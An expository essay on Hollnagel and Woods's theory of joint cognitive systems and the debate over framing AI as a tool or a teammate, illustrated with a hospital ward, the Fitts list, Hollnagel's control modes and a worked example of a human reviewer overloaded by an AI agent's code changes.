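# Joint Cognitive Systems and the Question of Whether AI Is a Tool or a Teammate

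## Tools, teammates and the joint-system view

A joint cognitive system is one or more people and the machines they work with, analysed as a single system with its own performance. The psychologists Erik Hollnagel and David Woods put this idea at the centre of cognitive systems engineering, a field they began in the early 1980s to study and design such systems. Their early cases came from nuclear control rooms. More recently, some researchers have applied the idea to a dispute over whether designers should think of an artificial intelligence (AI) as a tool that people use or as a teammate that works alongside them. These researchers offer the joint system as an alternative to both.

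A hospital ward might use software that estimates, from vital signs and laboratory results, which patients are likely to deteriorate in the next few hours. A nurse sees a high score for a patient who looks well. If the software is a tool, she treats the score like a thermometer reading, decides how much weight to give it, and answers for what she does next. If it is a teammate, it has a role on the ward. It watches patients she cannot see, and its designers should make it warn her in time, give grounds for the warning, and perhaps alert someone else if nobody responds. On the joint view, nurse and software form one system for noticing deterioration. Researchers judge that system by its joint performance, which here means how many deteriorating patients the pair catches, how early, and with how many false alarms. An accurate score does badly by this measure if nurses have learned to ignore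 it.

### AI as a tool

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known defender of the tool framing, the view that designers should build AI as a powerful instrument, or "supertool", under human control. According to James McCarthy's review of the debate, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), Shneiderman thinks the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do differently, and that it obscures human responsibility. In his approach, users preview what the system would do, select and start an action, and then manage its execution.

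All of this is compatible with strong automation. Shneiderman treats human control and computer automation as separate dimensions and wants high levels of both. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, illustrates the combination with a digital camera, which handles light sensing and image stabilisation while the photographer keeps control of the picture. Tong traces this outlook to Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to augment the human intellect.

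Advait Sarkar also defends the tool framing and objects to the phrase "human-AI collaboration". Nobody says that a carpenter collaborates with a hammer or a surgeon with a scalpel, and he would reserve the word for an AI that behaves like a human collaborator in all important respects. The case for this position is strong on the ward, where the nurse has a licence and a duty of care and the software has neither. If the design leaves the decision to her, the person who decides is also the person who is liable.

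### AI as a teammate

Defenders of the teammate framing want designers to build AI that coordinates with people as a member of a team, and most of them deny that it has to resemble a human. Nancy Cooke, who studies team cognition at Arizona State University, explained why in *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion that McCarthy opened on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's forum. She defined a team as interdependent members with different roles who work toward a common goal. Animals can meet that definition, and she suggested thinking of machine teammates as members of another species, which does not put the machine in control.

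Mica Endsley, who led a National Academies study of human-AI teaming, gave three reasons for the team framing in the same discussion: human-AI groups fit the definition of a team, the concept directs attention to mutual support and backup, and the need for coordination grows as the technology becomes more capable. The last reason is the hardest to dismiss for those who see AI as a tool, because software that reorders the ward's task list at night needs coordination in a way that a hammer does not.

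Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass set a stricter standard for teammates in 2007. By McCarthy's account, they required a teammate to share mental models (working pictures of the task and of one another), share a common goal, put the group's needs before its own, see interdependence as a good thing, know and fulfil its role, and trust the others and be trusted by them. They concluded that machines don't meet this standard, mainly because machines lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness. Later writers reply that this is true of existing machines but could change. In January 2026, Samu, Khan and colleagues reviewed AI for decision support, including in healthcare, in *AI as Teammate or Tool?* and found the systems still largely passive.

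Michael Rayo of Ohio State University distrusts both labels. In McCarthy's discussion, he agreed that machines are not human teammates, but he also called the word "tool" dangerous because it hides how a machine changes its user's thinking. He argued that a machine that takes in data and puts out a conclusion is very different from other equipment. The nurse's case supports his argument, because a high score changes what she looks for at the bedside before she has decided whether to believe it. Rayo starts instead from joint activity, meaning the ways people and machines together detect events, make sense of them and respond.

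### Control rooms and expert systems

That starting point is about forty years old. In *Anomaly Response*, Woods and Hollnagel trace the field to studies of control centres, above all in nuclear plants. They describe the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania as a "fundamental surprise" that led several countries to re-examine how teams of operators handle emergencies. They report that the next year, observers watched operators deal with faults in a full-scale training simulator. One operator kept walking over to the reactor displays at the right moment, and the observers could not see what had prompted him. When they asked, the operators gave only vague answers. Interviews alone were evidently a poor way to learn how the work got done, which is one reason to watch people and equipment together.

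Automation had meanwhile changed the operator's job. According to John Flach's (2017) summary in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*, the control engineer Jens Rasmussen saw operators moving from direct control to supervision. He expected automatic systems to meet situations that their designers had not foreseen, leaving people to diagnose the trouble and improvise. Rasmussen wanted computers to present results in a form that fits how the operator makes decisions, and he warned that a designer who misjudged this could leave the operator worse off than with the old equipment. Hollnagel and Lind (1982) had already written in *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems* that neither control theory nor human factors, the study of how people and equipment fit together, could solve the problems of such complex systems.

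Hollnagel and Woods proposed their replacement in 1983 in *Cognitive Systems Engineering: New wine in new bottles*, republished in 1999. They described a person and machine by the cognitive functions the two carry out as a whole, and rejected mechanically breaking that whole into parts. They observed that operators have a model of the machine, and that the machine has an image of the operator built into it. For example, software that pages a nurse every ten minutes is designed as if the nurse had no other work. The designer's job is to make that image match the actual user.

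The argument also extended to expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge to recommend diagnoses or other solutions. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, described a hypothetical system in which the user starts a session, the machine asks for data and offers a solution, and the user may request an explanation before accepting or overriding the solution. Woods pointed out that this design uses the human as an interface between the machine and the world. The user is left to enter data and catch bad answers, and almost nobody had studied how well people catch them. Catching bad answers takes skill, which may fade in users who no longer solve the problems themselves.

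Woods therefore redefined "system" to include the user, and "effective" to mean that the pair does better than either part could alone. He was arguing about a type of design and did not count failures, so he left readers to judge how many real products resembled his example. The ward software, which gives a nurse a score to accept or ignore, is close to that type of design.

### Function allocation and the substitution myth

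Most engineers of the period instead used function allocation, which divides a job's tasks between people and machines, usually by giving each task to whichever does it better. Its founding document is a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by Paul Fitts, that lists eleven comparisons between the two. According to the list, people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. Such lists were later nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

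On a literal reading, the designer automates whatever machines do better and leaves the rest to the operator. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that no refinement of the lists could make this work, because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. The method assumes that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the job as it was, which critics call the substitution myth. If software takes over watching vital signs, the nurse has to weigh alerts, learn where the score is unreliable, explain to a doctor why she overrode it, and still recognise a failing patient with less practice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had similarly observed that automating industrial plants may expand the problems with the human operator that it was supposed to remove. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to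 stop asking who does what and instead ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They show that Fitts and his co-authors foresaw much of the criticism. Fitts and his co-authors cautioned against assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down, and they warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some manual skill. De Winter and Dodou read the list as a rough theory of which functions end up automated, and they think it describes aviation, robotics and driving fairly well. Fitts himself called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962, and De Winter and Dodou concede that machines have since caught up on some of its eleven points. Their sharpest complaint is that the rival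 theories give no explicit answer on whether to automate a particular function and are hard to prove wrong.

Dekker and Woods have the stronger argument about substitution, since even the Fitts report recognised that automation can erode the operator's skills. But the complaint about missing answers still stands. A hospital that buys the ward software has to decide whether the software may summon the emergency team or only notify the nurse, and that is an allocation of function under any theory. The textbook *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* (2025) still treats deciding who does which task as the founding problem of automation.

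### Four questions and a test

The hospital's decision depends on four questions that apply however we frame AI: who has final control, who is responsible for the outcome, what the machine must show its user, and how users will treat it.

Control and accountability can belong to different parties. Woods observed that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both authority and responsibility. His machine consultant receives no responsibility, and the user who keeps it may have authority only in name. If the consequences of a wrong override would be too serious for her, she will accept every recommendation, or she will look for reasons to reject them all. Defenders of the tool framing respond by giving the human both control and responsibility. Defenders of the teammate framing can reply that teams have leaders and members, and that a machine teammate need not lead.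 Accountability is harder for them to explain, because a hospital can discipline a negligent nurse but has no comparable way to hold software to account.

The information a machine should show depends on what its user needs to predict. Rayo wants machines to be observable, predictable and directable, so that people can see what they are doing, anticipate what they will do next and redirect them. *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* describes a study in which Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists who used a neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer. The pathologists needed to learn the network's strengths and limitations, and they wanted to know its design objective and the kind of data behind it. Interviews like these show what information professionals want, but not whether having it improves diagnosis.

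Users may ignore the designer's framing. Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, wrote in McCarthy's discussion that he blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer but is more likely to blame a computer or robot that does something harmful. He argued that people regularly treat complex machines as teammates, and that this gives researchers a reason to permit the idea. Those who prefer to treat AI as a tool may instead see a worrying habit that designers should discourage.

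Supporters of the joint view can claim to make the choice between tool and teammate unnecessary if they can answer all four questions from their own premise, that designers should design for the joint performance of people and machines. If they have to borrow an answer from either framing, or have no answer, the view still has the problems it was supposed to remove. Whether an answer is borrowed depends on the reason for it, so they can reach the same conclusion as a rival without borrowing. If they say the nurse should have the last word because she and the software together then catch more deteriorating patients, the answer is their own, and evidence from another ward could overturn it. They borrow from the tool framing if they say she should have it because software is only an instrument, and from the teammate framing if they say the software owes her an explanation as any colleague would.

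The verdict may differ from one question to the next. Measurements of joint performance could help settle who should have the last word, but it is harder to see how counting the patients caught could show who should be held responsible for a missed patient. The language of the joint view's own supporters also gives some reason for suspicion. Dekker and Woods rejected function allocation, then urged designers to turn automated systems into "team players". When McCarthy asked which capabilities a machine must have to be considered a teammate, Rayo recast the question as one about technology that supports joint activity, then said he would "borrow" his answer from a well-known "team player" paper.

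## What a joint cognitive system is

To judge a system by its joint performance, a designer has to know what belongs to the system. Hollnagel and Woods defined a cognitive system several times between the early 1980s and 2005, and their definitions do not all cover the same things. Over that period, their focus moved from what a system knows to what it does.

### From inner knowledge to keeping order

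The earliest definition, which Flach quotes in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, says that a cognitive system acts toward goals, manipulates symbols, guides itself by knowledge of the world and can view a problem in more than one way. It also uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and change its actions. Hollnagel and Woods thought that people obviously met this definition and that machines potentially did, but they called a person and machine regarded as a whole "definitely a cognitive system".

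In 1985 Woods kept most of this but left out symbol manipulation. In his account, a cognitive system pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and modify its actions. Both incoming data and its own concepts guide what it does. He described a human and an artificial cognitive system, when integrated, as forming another cognitive system, and compared this with Gestalt principles in perception, under which a whole is more than the sum of its parts. On this view, two hospitals could give equally good nurses the same software, arrange the work differently, and end up with systems that perform differently.

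Twenty years later, Hollnagel and Woods set out the theory in two volumes. Hollnagel was the principal author of *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2005), which covers theory, and Woods was the principal author of *Joint Cognitive Systems: Patterns in Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2006), which covers practical cases. *Cognitive systems* (Bade, 2008), a review of both books for librarians, quotes the 2005 book's definition of a cognitive system (p. 22) as one that learns from experience to act differently in order to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends".

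Entropy is a measure of disorder, and things left to themselves tend toward more of it. A heated room cools, a medicine cupboard empties, and a program stops working as the software around it changes. An anti-entropic end is a state that would decay unless something maintained it, such as an aircraft holding its altitude, a patient remaining stable or a program continuing to run. The definition no longer mentions knowledge or planning. An observer only needs to check whether the system's behaviour changes with experience and whether the change helps to maintain order.

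The revision is consistent with Hollnagel's criticism of the information-processing approach to psychology, which Bade reports began in the 1970s. That approach explains behaviour by the steps a mind performs on information it receives, whereas Hollnagel and Woods hold that people actively search for and select information. A definition based on behaviour also lets the analyst avoid arguing about whether a machine really knows anything.

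The same book gives a looser definition on page 78, "a simple system capable of anti-entropic behavior" (quoted in Sanderson, 2017, *Understanding Cognitive Work*). This definition does not require the system to learn. The table applies the three later definitions literally to three cases.

| | Woods, 1985 | Hollnagel and Woods, 2005, p. 22 | Hollnagel and Woods, 2005, p. 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions | Changes its behaviour from experience in order to keep order | Can keep order |
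| Thermostat | Out: it has a target but no knowledge of itself | Out, unless it learns the household's habits | In: it holds the room's temperature against the weather |
| Hammer | Out | Out | Out |
| Language model | Disputed: does it know anything about itself? | In, if it can adjust to the results of its actions | In, if it has something to keep in order |

Sanderson takes the looser definition to cover a human or "an intelligent device of some kind", which would probably exclude an ordinary thermostat, although the definition's wording does not exclude it.

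The language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, is the hardest case to classify. Under the 1985 definition, its status depends on whether it has knowledge of itself, which people disagree about. Under the definition on page 22, its status depends on how someone has set it up. A trained model that answers one question and stops has no opportunity to learn from the result. The same model fits that definition much better inside an AI agent, which is software that lets a model take actions and see what happens. For example, an agent can run a test, see it fail, rewrite the code and try again. In that case, the classification applies more to the whole arrangement than to the model inside it.

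### What makes the system joint

The hammer meets none of the three definitions, but it can still be part of a joint cognitive system. According to Sanderson's account of the 2005 book, a joint cognitive system is a cognitive system combined with other cognitive systems, artefacts it uses in its work, or both. The artefacts may be physical or social, such as rules. A carpenter with a hammer is therefore a joint cognitive system, and so is a nurse with a paper chart and a protocol for calling the emergency team. Bade notes that the concept also covers whole organisations and systems made up only of machines.

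An analyst therefore does not need to decide whether the ward software is a cognitive system or an elaborate chart, because the nurse and the software together are a joint cognitive system either way. Hollnagel and Woods can then claim that the opposition between people and machines disappears, because the analysis does not depend on which side the software falls.

Hollnagel and Woods describe the relation between the parts as co-agency, meaning that the parts act together on something else, such as a patient's condition. Studies of interaction, by contrast, look at what passes between a person and a screen. Hollnagel and Woods also think it practical to describe a joint system as if it had a purpose. In practice this is often the purpose of its human part, though they allow that larger bodies such as organisations may have purposes of their own.

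Hollnagel and Woods consider some joint systems better than others. Bade singles out their distinction, for which they cite the philosopher Don Ihde, between two ways equipment can relate to its user. In an embodiment relation, the artefact extends the operator's body and amplifies what the operator can do, as a stethoscope lets a nurse hear a heart. In a hermeneutic relation, the artefact interprets the process for the operator, who comes to know the artefact's presentation instead of the process. A nurse who reads the risk score and no longer looks at the patient has a hermeneutic relation to the software. Hollnagel and Woods want designers to produce embodiment, and they suspect that the more sophisticated a computer becomes, the more people will depend on it as an interpreter.

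This preference does not follow from the definition, since a nurse who only reads the score still forms a joint cognitive system with the software. It is also hard for machine learning to satisfy, because a score calculated from dozens of measurements is already an interpretation. A designer could move the software toward embodiment by showing the measurements behind the score, but the nurse would still rely on the software to combine them.

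In their 2005 book, Hollnagel and Woods also argue that a short menu of choices makes a system easier to use in situations the designer foresaw but forces users to behave like automata in all others. They were equally doubtful about interfaces that adapt to the user. They reasoned that people adapt to one another well because each person is a good model of other people, and that artefacts were unlikely to become good models of their users in the foreseeable future. Language models have weakened that forecast, since they adjust to a user's wording and apparent knowledge far better than the software of 2005 did. The underlying principle, that controlling something takes a good model of it, does not depend on the forecast.

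### Where the system ends

If anything a person uses can belong to the system, the analyst needs a way to decide what to leave out. In their 2005 book, Hollnagel and Woods ask whether a thing matters to how the joint system functions and whether the system can control it. A thing that meets both conditions is part of the system. Something that matters but that the system cannot control is part of the environment, and the system has to cope with it.

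Hollnagel and Woods use driving as an example. A driver and a car form the smallest joint system, because the driver needs the car and can steer it. The road matters just as much, but the driver cannot resurface it or change its route, so it is part of this system's environment. Hollnagel and Woods then widen the system to include the roads, and again to include the traffic. The larger system can include the road because it also includes more control, such as that of the authority that maintains the road. Similarly, a driver and car can only react to a badly timed traffic light, while a system that includes traffic management can retime it.

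The boundary of a joint cognitive system depends on the question under study. Harris reports that Hollnagel compared the layers around an airliner to the skins of an onion, and that the choice of unit of analysis sets the system's boundary. New technology can also move the boundary. Hollnagel's *Flight decks and free flight* (2007) examines a plan to replace managed flight with free flight, in which crews would have more freedom to choose their routes. Hollnagel concluded that the plan would considerably change both the boundaries of the joint systems and the demands on control. He wanted researchers to understand those changes before they asked how well pilots would perform.

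On the ward, the rule can classify identical software differently. If the nurses can change the score at which an alarm sounds, the alarm setting is inside their system. If only the manufacturer can change it, the setting is part of their environment. The boundary also affects how joint performance is measured. A slow response by the emergency team counts against the system only if the team is inside it. Otherwise, it is an outside condition that the system must allow for.

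### Staying in control

The second test relies on a notion of control that Hollnagel worked out in most detail for driving. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, a 2003 conference paper by Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, treated driver and car as one "joint driver-vehicle system". Such a system is in control of a situation if no unexpected conditions arise, or if it can avoid their unwanted outcomes. By this definition, the system is still in control when the car skids on ice if the driver and the anti-skid system recover together, whichever of them did more.

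Hollnagel and colleagues divided driving into four levels of control that run at the same time. Tracking keeps the car's speed and lane position, with corrections lasting less than a second. Regulating sets the target speed and the car's place among other vehicles, over a second to a minute. Monitoring follows hazards, signs and the state of the car for ten minutes to the whole journey. Targeting sets the destination and how the driver plans to get there. The driver and car together must be in control on all four levels, and trouble on one level can spread to another. A new arrival time, which is part of targeting, may lead to riskier manoeuvres, while a safety system that intervenes in tracking can disturb regulating.

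These levels describe what a joint system controls, while Hollnagel's contextual control model describes how well it does so. Stanton, in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, dates the model to 1993 and says it was meant to replace procedural models. Most models of the time, such as Rasmussen's "step-ladder", described an operator as working through a fixed procedure. Hollnagel objected that such models could not account for the flexibility and variety of operators' behaviour, or for their changing environment.

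The model is a cycle in which an event changes the system's current understanding of the situation, that understanding directs the next action, and the action produces new events. On the ward, a high score changes the nurse's understanding of the patient, so she counts his breaths, and the count is a new event that may confirm or change her understanding. The cycle can begin anywhere. For example, a nurse who expects a patient to worsen after surgery acts on her understanding before any alarm sounds.

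Hollnagel distinguished four modes of control by how the system chooses its next action. In the scrambled mode, the choice is close to random, as in a panic. In the opportunistic mode, it depends on whatever stands out at the time. In the tactical mode, the system follows a known procedure or plan and looks a limited distance ahead. In the strategic mode, it looks further ahead and weighs the present action against longer-term goals. The same person with the same equipment can pass through all four modes in one shift, so the modes describe a system in a particular situation, not its level of skill.

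Time has a strong influence on the mode. To stay in control, a system must satisfy this condition:

time to evaluate + time to choose + time to act ≤ time available

If the left side is larger, events arrive faster than the system can deal with them, and it must fall behind or cut something short. Feigh and Pritchett, who worked on support for airline operations, report that earlier studies found time constraints to be a major factor in how individuals make decisions and in which control mode they work. They concluded that no single method of support would suit every situation, and proposed systems with several modes.

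### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI agent submits a change to a company's software every 5 minutes, starting at the beginning of the day. A human reviewer has to accept or reject each change. She needs 4 minutes to evaluate it, 1 minute to choose a response and 1 minute to act, for instance by writing a comment or adding the change to the program. She therefore needs 6 minutes for each change, 1 minute more than the time between submissions.

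She can review 10 changes an hour. In an 8-hour day, 96 changes arrive and she reviews 80, leaving 16. Little seems wrong in the first half hour, when no more than one change is waiting at a time. But each change waits a minute longer than the one before it, and the eightieth waits 79 minutes.

Suppose that she starts in the strategic mode, asking whether each change fits the long-term design of the program. At some point she notices the queue and decides to clear it by the end of the day. Choosing and acting still take 2 minutes per change, so the saving has to come out of evaluation. How much she must save depends on when she decides:

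| When she decides | Changes waiting | Changes still to come | Time to evaluate each |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 hours | 8 | 48 | 2 minutes 17 seconds |
| After 6 hours | 12 | 24 | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| After 7 hours | 14 | 12 | 18 seconds |

With a little over two minutes, she can still work tactically, using a checklist to confirm that the tests passed, the change doesn't touch the payment system, and the agent deleted nothing it should have kept. With 80 seconds, she is likely to work opportunistically, opening files that have alarming names or caused trouble last week. With 18 seconds, her control is scrambled, and her decisions are barely better than guesses. Matching these times to modes is a judgement, because Hollnagel's model orders the modes but sets no time thresholds.

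This can happen even if all 96 changes are correct and the reviewer is as quick and careful as anyone in her profession. Testing the agent's code would find no problem, and neither would assessing her reviewing at an ordinary pace. The problem is the mismatch between how fast the agent produces changes and how fast she can review them, so examining only the agent or only the reviewer will miss it.

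Each remedy changes one term of the condition. The company could slow the agent to 10 changes an hour, which would make the time available equal the time needed, with none to spare. The agent could explain clearly what it changed and why, and if that cut evaluation to 3 minutes, the reviewer would just keep up. The company could also let one change in six through without review, which would save time but add risk. Under the boundary rule, the agent's pace is inside the reviewer's joint system if she can set it. If another department sets it, the pace belongs to her environment, and she can only review faster, leave changes waiting or complain.

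### Joint systems at work

The 2006 volume contains general claims about such situations. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), which uses the theory as the basis for its advice on new technology, summarises them in an appendix to *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024). Woods and Hollnagel look for three patterns where people, technology and work meet. Coordination is how people and equipment distribute their work and keep it synchronised with events. Resilience is the ability to anticipate surprises and adapt to them. Affordance is how well equipment fits the demands of the work. Their opposites are miscoordination, brittleness and clumsiness.

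They also propose what they call laws. The Law of Stretched Systems holds that people exploit every improvement to work more intensely and quickly, so the system again runs at capacity. In the code-review example, a manager who sees the reviewer keeping up at 12 changes an hour may raise the agent's output to 20, and the time condition fails again. The law is a reason not to count on the time a new tool seems to save.

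The Law of Demands is more open to question. It holds that, to a first approximation, what makes work difficult makes it hard for any joint system, whatever its mix of people and machines. This is plausible for demands such as missing information or conflicting goals. But long division is hard for people and trivial for a calculator, and the phrase "to a first approximation" leaves a lot of room for such exceptions.

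Bade quotes Woods's First Law of Cooperative Systems, that it is not cooperation "if either you do it all or I do it all". By this law, a reviewer who approves everything in 18 seconds has stopped cooperating. Sanderson quotes another principle, "Norbert's Contrast", which Woods and Hollnagel named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener. It holds that artificial agents are "literal minded and disconnected from the world", while people are sensitive to context and have a stake in outcomes. Literal-mindedness was a fairer criticism in 2006 than it is now, because language models can interpret loosely worded requests. The point about stakes has held up better, since the reviewer can lose her job over a bad change.

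Woods and Hollnagel derive design requirements from these claims. According to IFATCA's summary, these include observability and directability, which Rayo also wants, and observability covers what a process is likely to do next. Equipment should also help people shift their attention and see a problem from more than one point of view, for example by pointing out alternatives before they commit to one. On this account, the AI agent should show what it plans to change as well as what it has already changed, so that the reviewer can stop a bad plan before the agent carries it out across six files.

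The evidence for the laws comes mostly from close study of people at work, and Sanderson explains how a researcher gets from particular cases to a general claim. In 1994, Xiao recorded how anaesthetists prepare for operations. Xiao noted habits such as filling syringes in advance and laying them out in order, then described their purposes, such as providing reminders and reducing later workload. The last step was the general claim that experts simplify their later responses by anticipating what may happen and reorganising their workspace.

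Researchers also use "staged worlds", simulations that preserve the important features of a job. Smith and colleagues, including Woods, gave paramedics a simulated patient whose chest pain suggested a heart attack but came from a blocked artery in the lung. The researchers could compare how experienced and less experienced paramedics revised their first diagnosis, without waiting for a rare case.

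### The charge of vagueness

A theory that covers carpenters, hospital wards and air traffic can be criticized for excluding too little. Not every reviewer of the books makes this criticism. Bade admires both volumes and regrets that his own discipline has ignored them. De Winter and Dodou, who defend the Fitts list, make a related complaint, that the rivals of function allocation are hard to prove wrong. In a 2017 blog post that Flach discusses, Hollnagel acknowledged some confusion over whether "cognitive systems engineering" means systems engineering from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems. Flach thinks the second meaning was clearly the intended one, and that many researchers still break the system into parts.

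The definitions support the complaint better than any of these writers do. Two definitions in one book classify an ordinary thermostat differently. The boundary also shifts with the analyst's question, so two honest analysts may measure different systems under the same name. The laws, for their part, are hard to refute. Sanderson reports Woods and Hollnagel's claim that designers may ignore the laws but cannot escape the consequences. The laws explain a badly designed system's failure, but if the system succeeds, a defender can say that its operators adapted, so neither outcome counts against the laws. The basic idea is also older than the theory. *Design of joint systems*, which compares the joint cognitive systems approach with two others, describes the notion that people and technology form a functional unity as "as such not new".

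Hollnagel and Woods have a good reply to the objection that the boundary of a joint cognitive system is vague. According to IFATCA's summary, a basic premise of their field is that what counts as part of a system depends on perspective and purpose. An accountant likewise draws up different accounts for a shop and for the chain that owns it, and neither set is vague. The reply works only if analysts declare the boundary before they measure anything. Otherwise, a software supplier could raise its product's measured joint performance without changing the product, by moving the emergency team in or out of the system after seeing the results.

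In their 2006 volume, Woods and Hollnagel answer in principle the charge that nobody could prove the theory wrong. They want researchers to put abstract concepts "into empirical jeopardy" by using them to explain or predict particular situations. Sanderson cites an experiment by Vicente, who built two displays for controlling a heating process, only one of them based on a theory of how operators handle disturbances, so that performance could confirm or refute the theory. Hollnagel and colleagues similarly used their driving model to propose observable signs of lost control, which they graded as mild, serious or severe.

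The time condition is the easiest part of the theory to test. Anyone can time a reviewer, count the changes that arrive, and see whether she falls behind or starts to skim when the reviews require more time than she has. The definition of a cognitive system is much harder to test, because no observation would show that a nurse and her software do not form one.

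## Whether the definition settles the tool-or-teammate question

Some supporters of the joint view conclude from the definition of a joint cognitive system that designers can stop asking whether software should be a tool or a teammate. They can cite the 2006 volume, where Woods and Hollnagel write that the opposition between people and machines "disappears", along with the idea of substituting one for the other.

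Woods and Hollnagel were criticising engineers who keep updating the Fitts list, who grade machines by how much they do without an operator, or who divide work into tasks as though each task were independent of the rest. An engineer can give up all of these habits and still wonder whether to build a tool or a teammate, so the 2006 claim does not settle that question without a further argument.

### The argument for dropping the question

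The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers should try to improve joint performance, which belongs to the whole system and not to the person or the machine alone.
2. Joint performance depends on the coupling between the parts, meaning how information, control and timing pass between them.
3. "Tool" and "teammate" describe the status of one part, and say nothing about the coupling.
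4. Therefore, the choice between "tool" and "teammate" is not the design question.

Few people in the dispute reject the premise about joint performance. Shneiderman wants technology that supports human performance, and Endsley and her colleagues value teams because people in teams can outdo people working alone. But McCarthy observes that people and machines have rarely done measurably better together than either could separately. He cites a 2019 study by Duros and colleagues on identifying chemical compounds with certain properties. Chemists were right about 66% of the time and the machine about 72%. When the chemists' intuition guided the machine's data-gathering, accuracy rose to about 76%.

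The case for the premise about coupling goes back to 1985, when Woods called the configuration of human and machine "a critical determinant" of how the whole performs. He and Sorkin had analysed a pair in which the machine raises an alert and the person then checks it. They found that the pair could do significantly better or worse than the machine alone, depending mainly on how readily the machine raised alerts and how the person handled the workload.

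Woods also used coupling to explain why users sometimes rejected the advice of expert systems. Developers tended to see this as a problem with the users, and tried to win them over with extras such as computerised forms. Some suggested letting physicians enter facts they considered important, though the program would not use them. Woods thought the users' reluctance was very often a symptom of bad coupling, as when the program controlled the whole exchange.

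His best evidence for the premise about status comes from a study of human advisers. Around 1980, Alty and Coombs studied university computer users who sought advice from specialists. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser ran the conversation, asked for particular facts and gave a solution with little explanation, often to a problem that was only close to the real one. In the better meetings, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. All the advisers were human, so their status cannot explain why some meetings went better than others. However, the users in the successful meetings were experienced and may have been easier to advise, which weakens the comparison.

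Woods then described two ways to build better decision support. A program can criticise the user's plan, or a graphic display can show the problem in a way that lets the user judge the plan. Either can warn that a step is missing, remind the user of relevant information or point out a side effect. The same help can therefore come from a program that resembles a teammate or a display that resembles a tool.

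Defenders of either framing can fairly object that their label means more than the argument allows. Shneiderman's steps for using a tool and Endsley's mutual support between teammates both describe coupling. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than its conclusion, that a designer who has fully specified the coupling gains nothing by adding a label. A designer starting a project has not yet specified it, and a label may suggest what to consider. McCarthy reports this defence of the teammate framing. Researchers who know that human teams rely on shared mental models can ask which parts of such a model an AI system would need. Those who study people working with dogs can ask whether dogs have anything similar.

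The argument also assumes that calling an AI a tool or a teammate leaves the coupling unchanged, which would be false if people work differently with something they regard as a teammate. Interviews in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) give some reason to think they do. A researcher who studies software users said that once a language model feels like a collaborator, it is no longer obvious "who owns the outcome".

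### A choice that returns inside the system

The definition of a joint cognitive system does not settle whether AI should be a tool or a teammate, because it describes the whole system, and tools and teammates are parts. A carpenter and a hammer form a joint cognitive system that contains a tool, while two nurses on a night shift, with the ward's equipment, form one that contains teammates. The definition covers both cases, so a hospital could accept everything Hollnagel and Woods claim about such systems and still have to choose between a tool and a teammate.

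McCarthy shows that a person can adopt the joint activity framework and still favor the teammate metaphor. His review describes joint activity as a third perspective whose supporters find fault with both the "tool" and "teammate" labels and avoid them. He presents it more as a collection of methods and theories for getting the best performance from people and machines together than as a metaphor to guide design. He adopts its focus on the whole team's performance and its methods of measurement, yet "within the joint activity framework" he finds the teammate metaphor "particularly compelling".

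McCarthy's main reason for preferring the teammate metaphor is that humans have worked in teams for roughly 200,000 years, so their patterns of teamwork are well established and AI will need similar team skills to be fully effective. This is a weak reason, because our ancestors were making stone tools long before our species existed, so if long practice counts, it supports the tool metaphor at least as much. McCarthy also expects users to see AI systems as teammates whatever designers intend, which researchers can test. The objection holds even if his reasons are weak, because it depends only on his position being consistent, which it is.

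Other researchers still ask the question. Samu and colleagues start their review from the need to determine whether AI systems function as tools or as teammates. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which covers a field close to Hollnagel and Woods's, published a set of essays on the question titled *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025). The word "more" makes the choice a matter of degree. Software could then be tool-like in one respect, such as never acting unless someone starts it, and teammate-like in another, such as warning its user unprompted. Listing those respects begins to describe the coupling between the software and its user.

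*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes replacing both labels with a third, the "sidekick", a figure from popular and literary culture who does some of the work and also helps someone else do it. The paper applies the metaphor to projects in intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and reports that it led to design ideas that earlier approaches would have missed. That may be so, but a sidekick is still a kind of part, so the premise about status applies to the new label as much as to the old ones. A design team would still have to work out when the sidekick acts and when it helps.

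Supporters of the joint view have a better response to the objection: a machine's status can change during a single task. Lundberg and Johansson (2020) point out in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators* that automation is sometimes an object that the operator monitors and adjusts, and at other times acts more like a team member in controlling the situation. Their most striking example is the system that warns pilots when an aircraft is too close to the ground. When it commands "pull up", the pilot has no real alternative to obeying, so a system that was one instrument among many a minute earlier controls the pilot for that moment.

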